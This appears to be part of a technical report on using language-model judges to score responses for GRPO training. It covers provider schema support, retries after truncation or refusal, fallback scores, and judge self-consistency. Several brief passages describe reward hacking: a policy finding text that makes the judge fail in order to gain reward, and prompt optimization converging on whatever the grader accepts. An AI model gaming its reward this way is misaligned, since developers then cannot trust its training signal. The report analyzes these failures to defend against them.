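### What each provider accepts

A schema can limit a score to the range 1 to 10 either by setting `minimum` and `maximum` or by listing the permitted numbers. The Claude API accepts the list but returns an error if a request includes `minimum` or `maximum`, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation. OpenAI supports both methods, except that its fine-tuned models don't accept `minimum` and `maximum`. The Gemini API supports both methods for integers, according to Google's *Structured outputs* documentation.

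| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minimum` and `maximum` | Error | Accepted, except for fine-tuned models | Accepted |
| List of permitted numbers | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Optional fields | Accepted | Not accepted, but a required field can be null | Accepted |
| Order of fields in the reply | Required fields first, then optional ones | As in the schema | As in the schema, from Gemini 2.5 on |

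The schema for the running example uses a list and makes both fields required, so by these rules it should work with all three.

Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs) can hide the difference from the developer. Most of their helpers remove an unsupported limit from the schema and add it to the field's description as text, so the API receives a plain integer field. Helpers that validate replies then check them against the original limits. If the judge writes an out-of-range score such as 85, these helpers raise an error after the call, whereas a list of permitted numbers in the schema would have prevented that score.

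Support also changes over time. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for `minimum` and `maximum` in November 2025. According to dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, last verified in February 2026, Gemini silently ignores keywords it doesn't support, including `exclusiveMinimum`. If that still holds, a developer who writes the lower limit as "greater than 0" instead of "at least 1" gets no lower limit and no error message. dottxt sells a competing service, so a test call is a better guide than its table.

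Numbers also avoid a problem with text labels. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the output will match the capitalization of the permitted strings, so a judge choosing between "Good" and "Very good" might return "Very Good". A program that looks for an exact match would treat that as a failure.

### The order of the fields

An explanation can influence the score only if the judge writes it first. The schema above lists the explanation first and requires both fields, which preserves that order with all three providers.

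Suppose the developer removes the explanation from the `required` list and leaves the rest of the schema unchanged. Anthropic's API puts required fields before optional ones, so the judge now writes the score first and the explanation, if any, afterwards. Every reply still passes validation, so validation doesn't reveal the change. Gemini 2.5 or later keeps the explanation first with the same schema. OpenAI rejects the schema because every field must be required.

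Putting the score first isn't necessarily worse, and it helped the smaller judge in Zhang and colleagues' study. The danger is testing one order and training with the other. Logging the raw replies, not just the parsed fields, shows the actual order.

Anthropic warns that the model may refuse if the explanation field's description asks for its thinking or step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. If the judge reasons before its visible reply, as many current models can, that reasoning can affect the score whether the explanation comes before or after it.

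### Tool calls and second models

A tool is a function that a model can call by generating its name and arguments. To collect scores, the developer defines a tool, such as `submit_score`, with the same two fields as arguments and forces the judge to call it. The tool doesn't have to do anything, since the program only reads the arguments. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used forced tool calls for three Claude judges and an enforced schema for a Gemini judge.

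A forced tool call can still have invalid arguments. Anthropic guarantees valid arguments only when the developer sets the tool to strict, which makes the API constrain them with the same kind of grammar as a JSON reply. With OpenAI, every function call uses at least JSON mode, so arguments without a strict schema are valid JSON but may have the wrong fields. A strict tool call is about as reliable as an enforced schema. OpenAI recommends tools for connecting a model to other software and a schema for structuring its replies, so a schema suits a score better.

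A developer can also let the judge write freely and have a second model extract the score under a schema. Each score then takes two calls, so a group of eight needs 16. The second model can also misread the text, or make up a score if the judge never gave one. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to fit the schema, so it can invent values when the input is unrelated to it. The extraction schema should therefore permit null as well as the numbers from 1 to 10, so the program can record a missing score.

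If the judge reliably ends with a score in double brackets, a regular expression can extract it without a call to a second model. The second model is useful mainly for judges that can't follow a format or that grade worse when made to follow a schema.

### Replies that escape the schema

Even with constrained decoding, a reply can lack a valid score:

- **Refusals.** If the judge declines to answer for safety reasons, its refusal may not follow the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it with a stop reason, but the request still returns the usual success code and the developer still pays for the tokens, so a program that checks only the code will try to parse the refusal as a score.
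- **Truncation.** If the reply reaches the token limit, the JSON breaks off, possibly before the score. Both providers report this as the reason the reply ended.
- **Content filters.** OpenAI may stop a reply partway through because it contains restricted content, and it reports this separately as well.

Before parsing a reply, the program should check why the reply ended. It should count truncations and refusals separately, because a higher token limit can fix a truncation but not a refusal. If the explanation comes before the score, a long explanation can use up the tokens needed for the score. Anthropic's schemas can't limit the length of a string, so the developer has to ask for a brief explanation in the field's description and leave plenty of room in the token limit.

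Even a large judge can fail often when its replies are truncated. In a pilot study, Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare pairs of responses to 80 prompts, ten times each, and reply with A, B or tie in ordinary text. The program couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's replies, compared with about 0% of Claude's. Gemini's failed replies had run past the 4,096-token limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. Explanations for this judging prompt normally take a few hundred tokens, and Ayyagari attributes the long ones to repetition loops, in which the model keeps repeating the same text.

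The setup probably contributed to the loops. The judge ran at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, and with the smallest reasoning budget allowed. Ayyagari expects a normal budget to remove most of the failures, so the 24% isn't an estimate of how often Gemini 2.5 Pro fails in ordinary use.

With an enforced schema, the failure rate fell to about 0%, even though the explanation still came before the verdict. This is somewhat surprising, since a loop inside the explanation would also hit the limit. Ayyagari infers that the constraint helped prevent loops. In the full study, which used schemas and forced tool calls, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every combination of judge and benchmark, including MT-Bench, which used scores from 1 to 10.

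If each call failed independently with a probability of 24%, only 11% of groups of eight would have all their scores, compared with more than 98% at a failure probability of 0.2%. The pilot's failures weren't independent, though. Most items had at least nine valid verdicts out of ten, so a minority of items must have accounted for most of the failures, and one item failed all ten times. When failures cluster like this, fewer groups lose scores, but those groups lose more of them, and a simple retry is less likely to help.

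Ayyagari also stopped the full study automatically if more than 1% of the verdicts in a repeat run failed to parse. A training run could use a similar limit, since a rising failure rate may mean the policy has started to produce responses that cause the judge to return invalid verdicts.

The failure rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ as much as the models:

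| Study and setting | Invalid without a constraint | Invalid with one |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari: Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairwise verdicts | About 24% | About 0% |
| Fujinuma: Qwen2.5-3B, scores for summaries | About 98% | Not tested |
| Fujinuma: Llama-3.2-3B, scores for summaries | 17% to 24% | Not tested |
| Chavan: four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, structured data | 7% to 21% | 0% |

Chavan tested each model on 14 tasks, none of which involved judging, and each percentage represents one to three failures. A fifth model, Qwen3-4B, had no failures even without a constraint.

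### Whether the format affects the judgment

Constraining which tokens a model can write may also change what it concludes. As early as 2024, Tam and colleagues, whom Ayyagari cites, argued that format restrictions can alter how models behave on reasoning tasks. Experiments from 2026 have produced conflicting results.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing a schema can make small models less accurate. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 synthetic problems, such as short sums and logic puzzles. Ray compared asking for JSON in the prompt with using constrained decoding to enforce a schema that had only an answer field.

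| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers in valid replies | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid replies with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The schema nearly halved the number of correct answers, but the number that were both correct and readable by a program stayed almost the same. The main change was that unreadable replies became readable wrong ones. This is worse for a reward, because the program can detect and count missing scores but can't detect wrong ones.

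The arithmetic problems suggest one cause. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 32.2% of the answers were correct, but only 3.3% were both correct and valid. Most of the correct answers came in replies that broke the format, perhaps because the models were working through the sum in text, which a schema with only an answer field doesn't allow.

A smaller experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Across four models, accuracy was 26.8% with the answer-only schema and 36.5% when the schema also had a field for the reasoning. Accuracy was highest, at 40.7%, with letting the model solve the problem first and formatting the answer afterwards. Each figure is based on 400 problems.

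Lack of room to reason can't explain everything, however. Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. With JSON requested in the prompt, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, all were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only error was the length of the meeting. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, even though the model only had to copy the number from the request. A judge's score is also a single integer in a schema, so it might be prone to the same error, although this result comes from one very small model.

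The effect varied between models. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with the schema because its replies without one were so poor, and its accuracy also depended on which software ran the constrained decoding. Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model Ray tested, lost 15.3 percentage points, so the problem can persist in slightly larger models. Chavan cites Galeone and colleagues (2026), who found that constrained decoding made models with 7 to 9 billion parameters less accurate on mathematical problems.

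Chavan's own results favor constraints. With XGrammar, average content accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.986 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.777 to 0.991 for Llama-3.2-3B. Much of the difference from Ray's results probably comes from the tasks. Many of Chavan's tasks required the model to fill in fields or copy data, and a typical error in them was writing a price as text. In one receipt task, forcing Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini to write a number raised their accuracy from 0 to 1.

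Constraints didn't help when a model had misunderstood the task. When asked to search the web and send an email, Qwen3-0.6B only ever called the search tool, which the schema allowed. Llama-3.2-1B called both tools, so it got full marks for structure, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Judging takes more reasoning than copying a price, so Ray's problems may be the closer match. But the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that his advice to reason first and constrain the output later may not suit every judge. None of these experiments tested whether a schema changes how well a judge's scores match human ratings. Ayyagari found that judges' verdicts varied similarly between runs with and without enforced output, but that concerns consistency, not accuracy.

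A judge can also return a valid number when it has hardly assessed the response. Fujinuma found that on the 0 to 4 scale, Qwen2.5-3B favored 2 most as its first token, whereas the most common human rating was 3. Constrained decoding would have turned this model's unreadable replies into valid scores, but a great many of them would probably have been 2s. Google likewise advises developers to validate the values even when the JSON is correct.

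Before training, a developer can measure the effect by having the judge grade the same few hundred responses in free text and under the schema, several times each. If the average scores and the rankings within each group barely differ, the schema is safe to use. If they differ, the cause may be the masking or the system prompt describing the format, which Anthropic automatically adds to any request that uses structured outputs. A small set of human ratings can then show which version is more accurate.

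## Retrying failed calls and handling missing scores

A schema prevents most badly formatted replies, but a call to the judge can still time out, reach the token limit or end in a refusal. The program then needs rules for whether to call the judge again and what to record if it never gets a valid score (the fallback value, which can be a number or a blank). Retrying can raise the average score, and a poorly chosen fallback value can affect the training update more than the seven valid scores in the group.

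### Sorting failures by cause

Retrying a call can work after a dropped connection but not with a wrong access key, so the program must identify the error before it retries.

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Server error, timeout or rate limit | An error status, or no reply | Wait, then send the same call again |
| Rejected key or invalid request | An error status | Stop the run and fix the cause |
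| Truncation | The reply ended at the token limit | Retry with a higher limit |
| Refusal | A refusal field or stop reason | Retry once or twice, then record a missing score |
| Bad syntax | A complete reply that the parser can't read | Remove any wrapper, then retry with the error message |
| Out of range | A number that isn't on the scale | Retry with the scale restated |

The program should run the checks in this order because truncated replies and error pages from overloaded servers also fail to parse. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge*, a module for judge calls in its NeMo Gym reinforcement learning library, checks the status before parsing anything, so an authentication error isn't logged as malformed output. NVIDIA also advises developers to wrap only the judge call in this error handling. If it covers the whole scoring function, an ordinary bug, such as a missing key while the program assembles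 the prompt, is logged as a judge failure.

Raising the token limit fixes a truncated reply only if the judge was about to finish. A judge stuck in a loop will just repeat itself until it reaches the new limit. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, warned that failures in JSON mode and under a schema are rarer but more severe. A malfunctioning model can keep printing technically valid output until it reaches the limit, and the developer pays for all of it. It makes sense to raise the limit once or twice and then give up.

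*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) cites evidence that models often alternate between refusing and complying when they get the same harmful prompt again with a different random seed or temperature. A judge that refuses to score a response containing dangerous material may likewise score it on a similar retry.

Some syntax errors can be fixed without a second call. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and checked the replies with Pydantic, a Python library that validates data. Of 1,126 failed replies, 681 had the JSON inside a Markdown code fence (the rows of backticks that mark a block of code). Removing the fence made 327 of them valid. The other 354 had another error, usually a text field over its length limit.

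Out-of-range numbers seem to be rare in current models. They were never the main error in Verma's failures, although the schemas did limit some numbers. Clipping an out-of-range score, which means moving it to the nearest end of the scale, is risky. On the running example's scale, it would turn both an 85 and a 20 from a judge scoring in percentages into a perfect 10. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) clipped rewards to the range from 0 to 1, and the guide to OpenAI's *Graders* describes the same treatment for scores from a model.

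### A retry loop

The following pseudocode makes up to three attempts per score:

```
function get_score(question, response):
    original = build_judge_prompt(question, response)
    prompt = original
    limit = 1000                                  # tokens

    for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
        reply = call_judge(prompt, limit)
        cause, score = classify(reply)            # checks in the order of the table
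        log(response.id, attempt, cause, limit, prompt, reply)

        if cause is "valid":
            return score, "valid"
        if cause is "bad key or request":
            stop the run
        if cause is "server error":
            wait a random time, longer after each attempt
        if cause is "truncated":
            limit = 2 * limit
        if cause is "bad syntax" or "out of range":
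            prompt = original + reply + error_message(reply)

    return null, cause
```

The random wait keeps parallel calls from all retrying at once. Bhattarai and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 64 prompts, which takes 2,048 judge calls per training step, so without the random wait an overloaded server could receive hundreds of retries at the same moment. If the function can't get a score, it returns null with the cause of the failure. The code that assembles the group chooses the fallback value, since it has the count of other scores that arrived.

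Repeating an identical call at temperature zero often fails again, because the model gives much the same reply, with the same missing brace or the same loop. Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) ran their models at temperature zero in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* and note that this doesn't guarantee identical answers from repeated calls. But the differences are too small to rely on. Unless the server caused the failure, the retry should include the error message or change the token limit or temperature. Some judges don't let the developer set the temperature. In Verma's tests, the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all rejected the setting and ran at the provider's default.

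The error message has to name the actual error. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that failed most often in Verma's tests, put a code fence around all 475 of its first replies. The program returned the validation error and allowed up to three more attempts. On the second attempt, 240 replies were valid and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no reply had a fence, and every failure was a text field over its limit. In the end, 451 of the 475 calls succeeded.

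In the 24 cases that never passed, the same field was too long on every attempt. The first error messages didn't reveal this, because a fence causes a general JSON error that hides any errors inside it. In 23 of these cases, the model received only one message about length, just before its last attempt. Verma therefore suggests removing the fence first, validating what is left, and reporting any errors found there, but didn't test this. The totals offer some indirect support, since they imply that 144 replies went to a fourth attempt, each right after a message about length, and that 120 of these passed.

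Feedback can also affect the score. If the retry prompt includes the judge's earlier reply, the judge will probably keep its score and fix the format. Without that reply, the judge grades the response afresh and may give a different score. The message should state the rule ("a whole number from 1 to 10") without proposing a value, since a judge asked "did you mean 8?" is likely to answer 8.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a related risk in a system where one model proposes edits to a prompt. Automatic checks return the exact reason for each rejection, and the model gets three attempts before the system stops. Wahi warns that because the model stays in the same conversation and accumulates objections, it can end up proposing whatever the grader accepts instead of what the task requires. Starting every response with a fresh prompt is a simple precaution for a judge,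 since it keeps complaints about one reply from influencing the next grade.

### Whether schemas make retries unnecessary

Providers advertise schemas partly as a way to avoid retries and error handling. OpenAI tells developers there is "no need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses", and Anthropic likewise promises that schema violations will need no retries. Both claims concern format only. Anthropic's announcement, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, goes further and promises a codebase that "no longer needs failover logic or complex error handling". That is too strong for a training run, because refusals, truncations and server errors can still occur with a schema. AWS, which offers the feature for models on its platform, claims only that it reduces failed requests and retries.

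In Verma's tests, which gave the schema only in the prompt, 704 of 2,896 first attempts (24.3%) failed. Counting retries as well, failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Verma deliberately left out constrained decoding, so these figures can't contradict the providers' claims about it and, if anything, are a reason to use it.

The study also argues for keeping validation because Pydantic can check rules that a JSON schema can't express, such as whether two fields agree, even where a provider supports the whole schema. For example, a judge that returns ten criterion scores and their total could get the total wrong. In Verma's data, however, every reply that reached these checks passed them. The running example needs only one integer from a list of ten, which a schema can express completely. Validation there takes little work and guards against a provider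 that ignores part of the schema, while the retry loop will mostly deal with server errors, token limits and refusals.

### How many failures remain

If each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.05$ and three attempts, that is 0.000125, so a million responses would have about 125 missing scores. Each response would need only about 1.05 calls on average.

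Assuming that repeated calls fail independently is optimistic. Broadwater uses this assumption to estimate how often models give unsafe answers, but treats it as an approximation because repeated calls share a model, temporary server problems and rate limits. Repeated calls to a judge also share the response being scored, which can cause every call to fail. If 1% of responses always make the judge fail, because they trigger a refusal or a loop, then 10,000 in a million remain without a score however many times the program retries. Ordinary failures among the rest leave only another 124 without a score after three attempts.

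The failure rate on the first attempt hardly distinguishes the two situations, but the rates on later attempts do:

| | All failures independent | 1% of responses always fail, the rest 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt fails | 5% | 6% |
| Second fails, if the first did | 5% | 21% |
| Third fails, if the first two did | 5% | 81% |
| Missing scores per million after three attempts | 125 | 10,124 |
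| Groups of eight with a missing score | 0.1% | 8% |

(The last row assumes that the failures fall on groups at random.)

This is the main reason to log every attempt. If the failure rate rises from one attempt to the next, more retries are mostly a waste, and the developer should read the replies that keep failing. The rate can also fall, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Verma's study. By the counts above, 61% of its third attempts failed but only 17% of its fourth, presumably because the feedback had finally become relevant.

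### How retrying raises the average

Retrying until a reply parses also affects which scores are kept. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a response an 8 or a 4, so its average score is 6. Replies with an 8 parse 95% of the time, but replies with a 4 parse only 60% of the time. This could happen if the judge lists every fault when it gives a low score and reaches the token limit.

Write $p_s$ for the probability that the judge gives score $s$ and $v_s$ for the probability that a reply with this score parses. The accepted scores then have the distribution

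$$P(s \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p_s v_s}{\sum_t p_t v_t}$$

For the 8, this is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.300) = 0.613. The average accepted score is 8 × 0.613 + 4 × 0.387 = 6.45, almost half a point too high. Extra attempts reduce the share of missing scores from 22.5% after one attempt to 1.1% after three, but they don't correct this bias, because every accepted score comes from the same skewed distribution.

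Retries do help when the score depends on the response and not on chance. Suppose that half of the responses always get an 8 and the other half always get a 4, with the same parse rates as before. After one attempt, the average of the accepted scores is again 6.45, because many of the 4s are missing. After three attempts, 93.6% of the 4s have been parsed and the average falls to 6.07.

This bias varies between responses, so GRPO doesn't cancel it as it would a constant one. A response that always gets a 6 still averages 6, while one that gets a 4 or an 8 at random rises to an average of 6.45, which pushes the policy toward responses that the judge grades inconsistently. Averaging several valid scores doesn't remove the bias, because low scores are still more likely to fail to parse. The remedy is to make low scores parse as often as high ones. To check whether they do, a developer can take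 a few hundred failed replies from the log, grade the same responses again with a much higher token limit, and compare the new scores with the accepted ones.

### What to record when no score arrives

The effect of a fallback value is easiest to see in the group of eight responses from the beginning of this report, which scored 7, 7, 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 and 7. Suppose every call to the judge for the fifth response fails, and a successful call would have returned a 7.

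| Recorded for the fifth response | Advantage of the 8 | Advantage of the 6 | Advantage of each valid 7 | Advantage of the failed response | Gap between the 8 and the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, the score it deserved | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0 | +0.79 | −0.05 | +0.37 | −2.59 | 0.84 |
| 1, the bottom of the scale | +0.86 | −0.12 | +0.37 | −2.57 | 0.98 |
| 5.5, the midpoint | +1.69 | −1.15 | +0.27 | −1.86 | 2.84 |
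| 8, the previous score | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 | +1.46 | 3.34 |
| Nothing (drop the response) | +1.87 | −1.87 | 0 | None | 3.74 |
| Nothing (drop the group) | None | None | None | None | None |

**Zero.** The failed response gets by far the largest penalty in the group, and the response that the judge actually rated lowest gets almost none. The standard deviation causes this. The seven valid scores have a mean of 7 and squared deviations that add up to 2, so with a fallback value $f$ the variance of the whole group is

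$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2}{8} + \frac{7\,(7-f)^2}{64}$$

For $f = 0$, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 5.36. The standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2.37, so the advantage gap between the 8 and the 6 shrinks from 4 to 0.84.

An even lower fallback score would hardly punish the failed response more, because no advantage in a group of $n$ can fall below $-\sqrt{n-1}$, which is −2.65 for eight responses. It would mainly shrink the differences between the other responses. With a fallback of −100, the advantages of the responses that scored 8 and 6 differ by only 0.06. In a group of 32, the size that Bhattarai and colleagues used, a single failure can have an advantage as low as about −5.6.

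The effect of replacing a missing score with 0 depends on the scale. On a 1 to 10 scale, 0 is below the lowest possible score. If the program first rescales the scores to the range from 0 to 1, a reward of 0 corresponds to a score of 1, which does nearly as much damage. On a range from −1 to 1, a reward of 0 is the midpoint.

**The midpoint.** A score of 5.5 can reward or penalize the failed response, because GRPO compares it with the other scores in the group and not with the scale. Here it gives the failed response an advantage of −1.86. On a hard prompt where the other responses score 2, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2, it gives the failed response +2.43, the highest in the group. Training would then push the policy toward answering hard prompts with responses that the judge can't grade.

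**The previous score.** Hirota and colleagues used this fallback in panels of 50 model agents that repeatedly revised an estimate after seeing their neighbors' estimates. If retries failed, the program reused the agent's last valid estimate and marked it as a fallback. An agent's last estimate is a sensible guess at its next one, but in reinforcement learning the previous score belongs to a different response. In the table, the fifth response receives the fourth's score of 8 and gets an undeserved +1.46. This can also happen by accident if the program doesn't clear the score variable between responses.

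**Dropping the response.** Using only the seven valid scores changes the advantages least. Filling in the mean of the valid scores has a similar effect. The failed response gets an advantage of 0, and the other advantages are slightly larger in magnitude because the extra score lowers the standard deviation. The weakness is again selection. If the judge fails instead on the sixth response, which would have got a 6, the mean of the rest rises to 7.14. Each of the six 7s then gets an advantage of −0.41, while the sixth response gets no penalty, though it deserved one.

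**Dropping the group** avoids comparing an incomplete set of scores, but it discards seven valid scores for each missing one. If 1% of scores are missing at random, the program drops 7.7% of groups, and if 5% are missing, it drops 34%. Prompts that often lead to refusals, such as those on medicine or security, could largely disappear from training. The program can sample new prompts to refill the batch. Bhattarai and colleagues' code can do this for groups whose rewards are all equal, though they didn't use that option in their main run.

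### Whether a failure should count as the worst score

If the policy didn't cause the failure, dropping the response is the best choice in the table. But a policy may discover text that makes the judge loop, refuse or break the format. If the fallback value is higher than the score the response deserved, training reinforces that text. Dropping the response avoids reinforcing it but lets a bad response go unpenalized. Only the lowest possible score ensures that the policy never gains reward by making the judge fail.

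Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on questions about scientific documents. When the judge's output for a response was invalid, they gave the response a "conservative zero reward" instead of trying to repair the output. The policy's score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, so the zeros evidently didn't prevent learning. But they ran the training only once and didn't test another fallback value, so the experiment can't show whether the zeros helped.

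It also shows a drawback of counting an invalid reply as 0, which is that a worthless answer gets the same score. The share of zero rewards fell steadily during training, but part of that fall could have come from the judge producing fewer invalid replies rather than from better answers. Recording invalid replies separately would have shown how much each contributed.

Scoring a failed call as zero penalizes the response for an infrastructure fault unrelated to its quality. If timeouts are random, these penalties affect good and bad responses alike and mostly add noise. But the judge takes longer to process long responses, so timeouts and truncations are likely to affect them more often, and the policy would learn to write shorter responses. A complete outage does less harm than a partial one, because if all eight responses in a group score zero, their advantages are also zero.

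Wahi reports a failure in each direction, both from prompt optimization rather than reinforcement learning. In one, a judge rated code from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and a second model rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any of the required fields, and the parser silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system selected the broken prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but the paper also counts it among the automatic rejections.

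If every judge call failed and received a default score of 3, GRPO would have no training signal, because every advantage would be 0. The average reward would still look plausible, so a developer who watches only that curve might not notice. It is more dangerous when the judge fails on only some responses, because GRPO then compares the default 3s with real scores.

Wahi's other case resembles a fallback score of zero. A rewritten prompt asked a model for a list of findings, and the model returned valid JSON with correct classifications. The scoring script expected a single object and crashed on the list. Depending on how the surrounding code handled the crash, the system either halted or recorded a pass rate of 0% and discarded a good prompt.

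Both errors went unnoticed because the fallback looked like an ordinary score. OpenAI's graders avoid part of this problem. They return 0 when a model grader's output isn't a number or a Python grader's code crashes, but the API reference for OpenAI's *Graders* lists eleven true/false error flags that come with the reward. These include separate flags for a parse error, a refusal and a server error in the model grader, so a program that reads them can tell a failed call from a bad answer. The list is now mainly useful as a model for a developer's own logs because, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the evaluation product and its graders are scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026. OpenAI has also closed fine-tuning to new customers, and active customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

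NVIDIA's NeMo Gym treats failed calls differently from replies it can't parse. If a call fails, for instance because of a timeout or an authentication error, NeMo Gym writes the response to a separate failures file, leaves it out of the metrics, and can retry it when the run resumes. If a reply arrives but the parser can't read it, NeMo Gym counts it as a wrong answer, though each benchmark sets its own rule for empty replies. The entry for a failed call still contains a reward of 0.0, so a training program has to check the failure label before it uses the reward.

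This rule handles infrastructure faults well, but it penalizes the policy for every unreadable reply, and many are the judge's fault. Nearly every response would have counted as wrong with the small judge in Fujinuma's study that returned about 98% invalid replies. The logs can help separate failures caused by the policy's response from those caused by the judge. If the judge fails on one response after three attempts but grades the other seven, the response is the likely cause, and the lowest score is defensible. If failures rise across many unrelated prompts at once, the judge or the server is the likely cause, and the program should drop the responses or pause the run.

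When a failed response deserves a penalty, the program can apply it without distorting the other seven advantages. It can compute those from the valid scores alone and assign the failed response a fixed negative advantage, such as the lowest in its group. In the example, the 8 and the 6 would keep their +1.87 and −1.87, and the failed response would also get −1.87. The advantages would no longer add up to zero, which makes the update a little noisier, but one unreadable reply wouldn't obscure the difference between the best and worst responses.

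## Measuring how much a judge disagrees with itself

A valid score can still be partly random. If the judge gives a response an 8 in one call and a 6 in the next, the retry loop won't detect the disagreement, because both replies are valid. Before training, a developer can measure how often this happens by having the judge score the same responses several times.

### Scoring the same responses again

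The test needs responses like those the judge will see in training, and repeated calls that differ only by chance.

1. Take about 50 prompts from the training set and have the policy answer each one eight times, which gives 400 responses.
2. Have the judge score every response five times. The model version, prompt, schema, temperature, token limit and reasoning budget should match those of the training run.
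3. Make sure each call is a fresh one. A cache can return the earlier reply, and a locally run judge with a fixed random seed may repeat itself exactly. Both hide the noise. It also helps to spread the calls over several hours, because the load on the server can affect the result.
4. Leave failed calls blank. If the program fills them in with a fallback value, the judge seems to disagree with itself when some calls fail and to agree perfectly when they all do.
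5. Repeat the test during training, since the policy's responses change.

This takes 2,000 calls, about as many as one training step took in the experiment by Bhattarai and colleagues. Five scores give little information about any one response. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but notes that a judge that never picks a model in five runs could still have a 45% chance of picking it on each run. Averages over 400 responses are much more precise.

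To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a group has only four responses and the judge scores each one four times:

| Response | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.33 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.33 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 0 |

(The variances divide by 3, one less than the number of runs.)

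**Exact agreement** is the share of responses that get the same score in every run. Only D does, so exact agreement is 25%. This figure falls as the number of runs grows, because each new run is another chance to disagree. It should therefore be compared only between tests with the same number of runs.

**The flip rate** is the share of run pairs in which the scores differ. Four runs form six pairs. The scores differ in five of them for A, in four each for B and C, and in none for D, so the flip rate is 13 of 24 pairs, or 54%. More runs make this estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The flip rate counts a change from 7 to 8 the same as a change from 1 to 10.

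**The within-item standard deviation** takes the size of the change into account. The average of the four variances is 0.33, and its square root, 0.58 points, is an estimate of the judge noise.

GRPO depends on how the responses compare with each other, so the program also counts how often their order changes between runs. For each pair of responses, it checks whether two runs agree on which one scored higher, with a tie as a third possible outcome. In the table, the runs disagree in 24 of 36 cases, or 67%. Response A has the lowest average score, and its advantage is −1.51 in the second run, but in the third run it ties for the top score and its advantage is +0.58.

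### Why the sample should come from the policy's own groups

Whether noise of 0.58 points is a problem depends on how much the responses really differ. The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the two. It is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the judge noise, and $\tau$ is the true spread, the standard deviation of the scores that a noise-free version of the judge would give to the responses in the group. The developer can't observe $\tau$ directly. The variance of the mean scores is slightly too high, because each mean still contains some noise, so the estimate subtracts that part. With $K$ runs,

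$$\hat\tau^2 = \text{Var}(\text{mean scores}) - \frac{\hat\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

The four means in the table have a variance of 0.167. Subtracting 0.333/4 leaves 0.083, so the true scores have a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. The ICC is 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.333) = 0.20, which means a fifth of the variance in a single score reflects differences that would persist if the judge scored the same items again.

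If we add four responses to a much harder prompt, with the same pattern of scores but four points lower (3, 2, 4, 3 and so on), the eight means range from 3 to 8 and their variance is 4.71. The ICC rises to 0.93, even though the noise is the same and the judge is no better at separating answers to the same prompt.

GRPO never compares a response to the easy prompt with a response to the hard one, so the 0.93 is irrelevant to training. The developer should estimate $\tau^2$ within each group, average it over the groups, and use that average in the formula. A ready-made set of good, mediocre and terrible answers would mislead for the same reason. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that reliability measures based on observed scores can't separate the judge's stability from variation among the samples.

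In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small, older OpenAI models graded two responses to each of 29 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, scoring each response 50 times. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variance in scores arose within questions, from repeated grading, and the other 55.3% from differences between questions.

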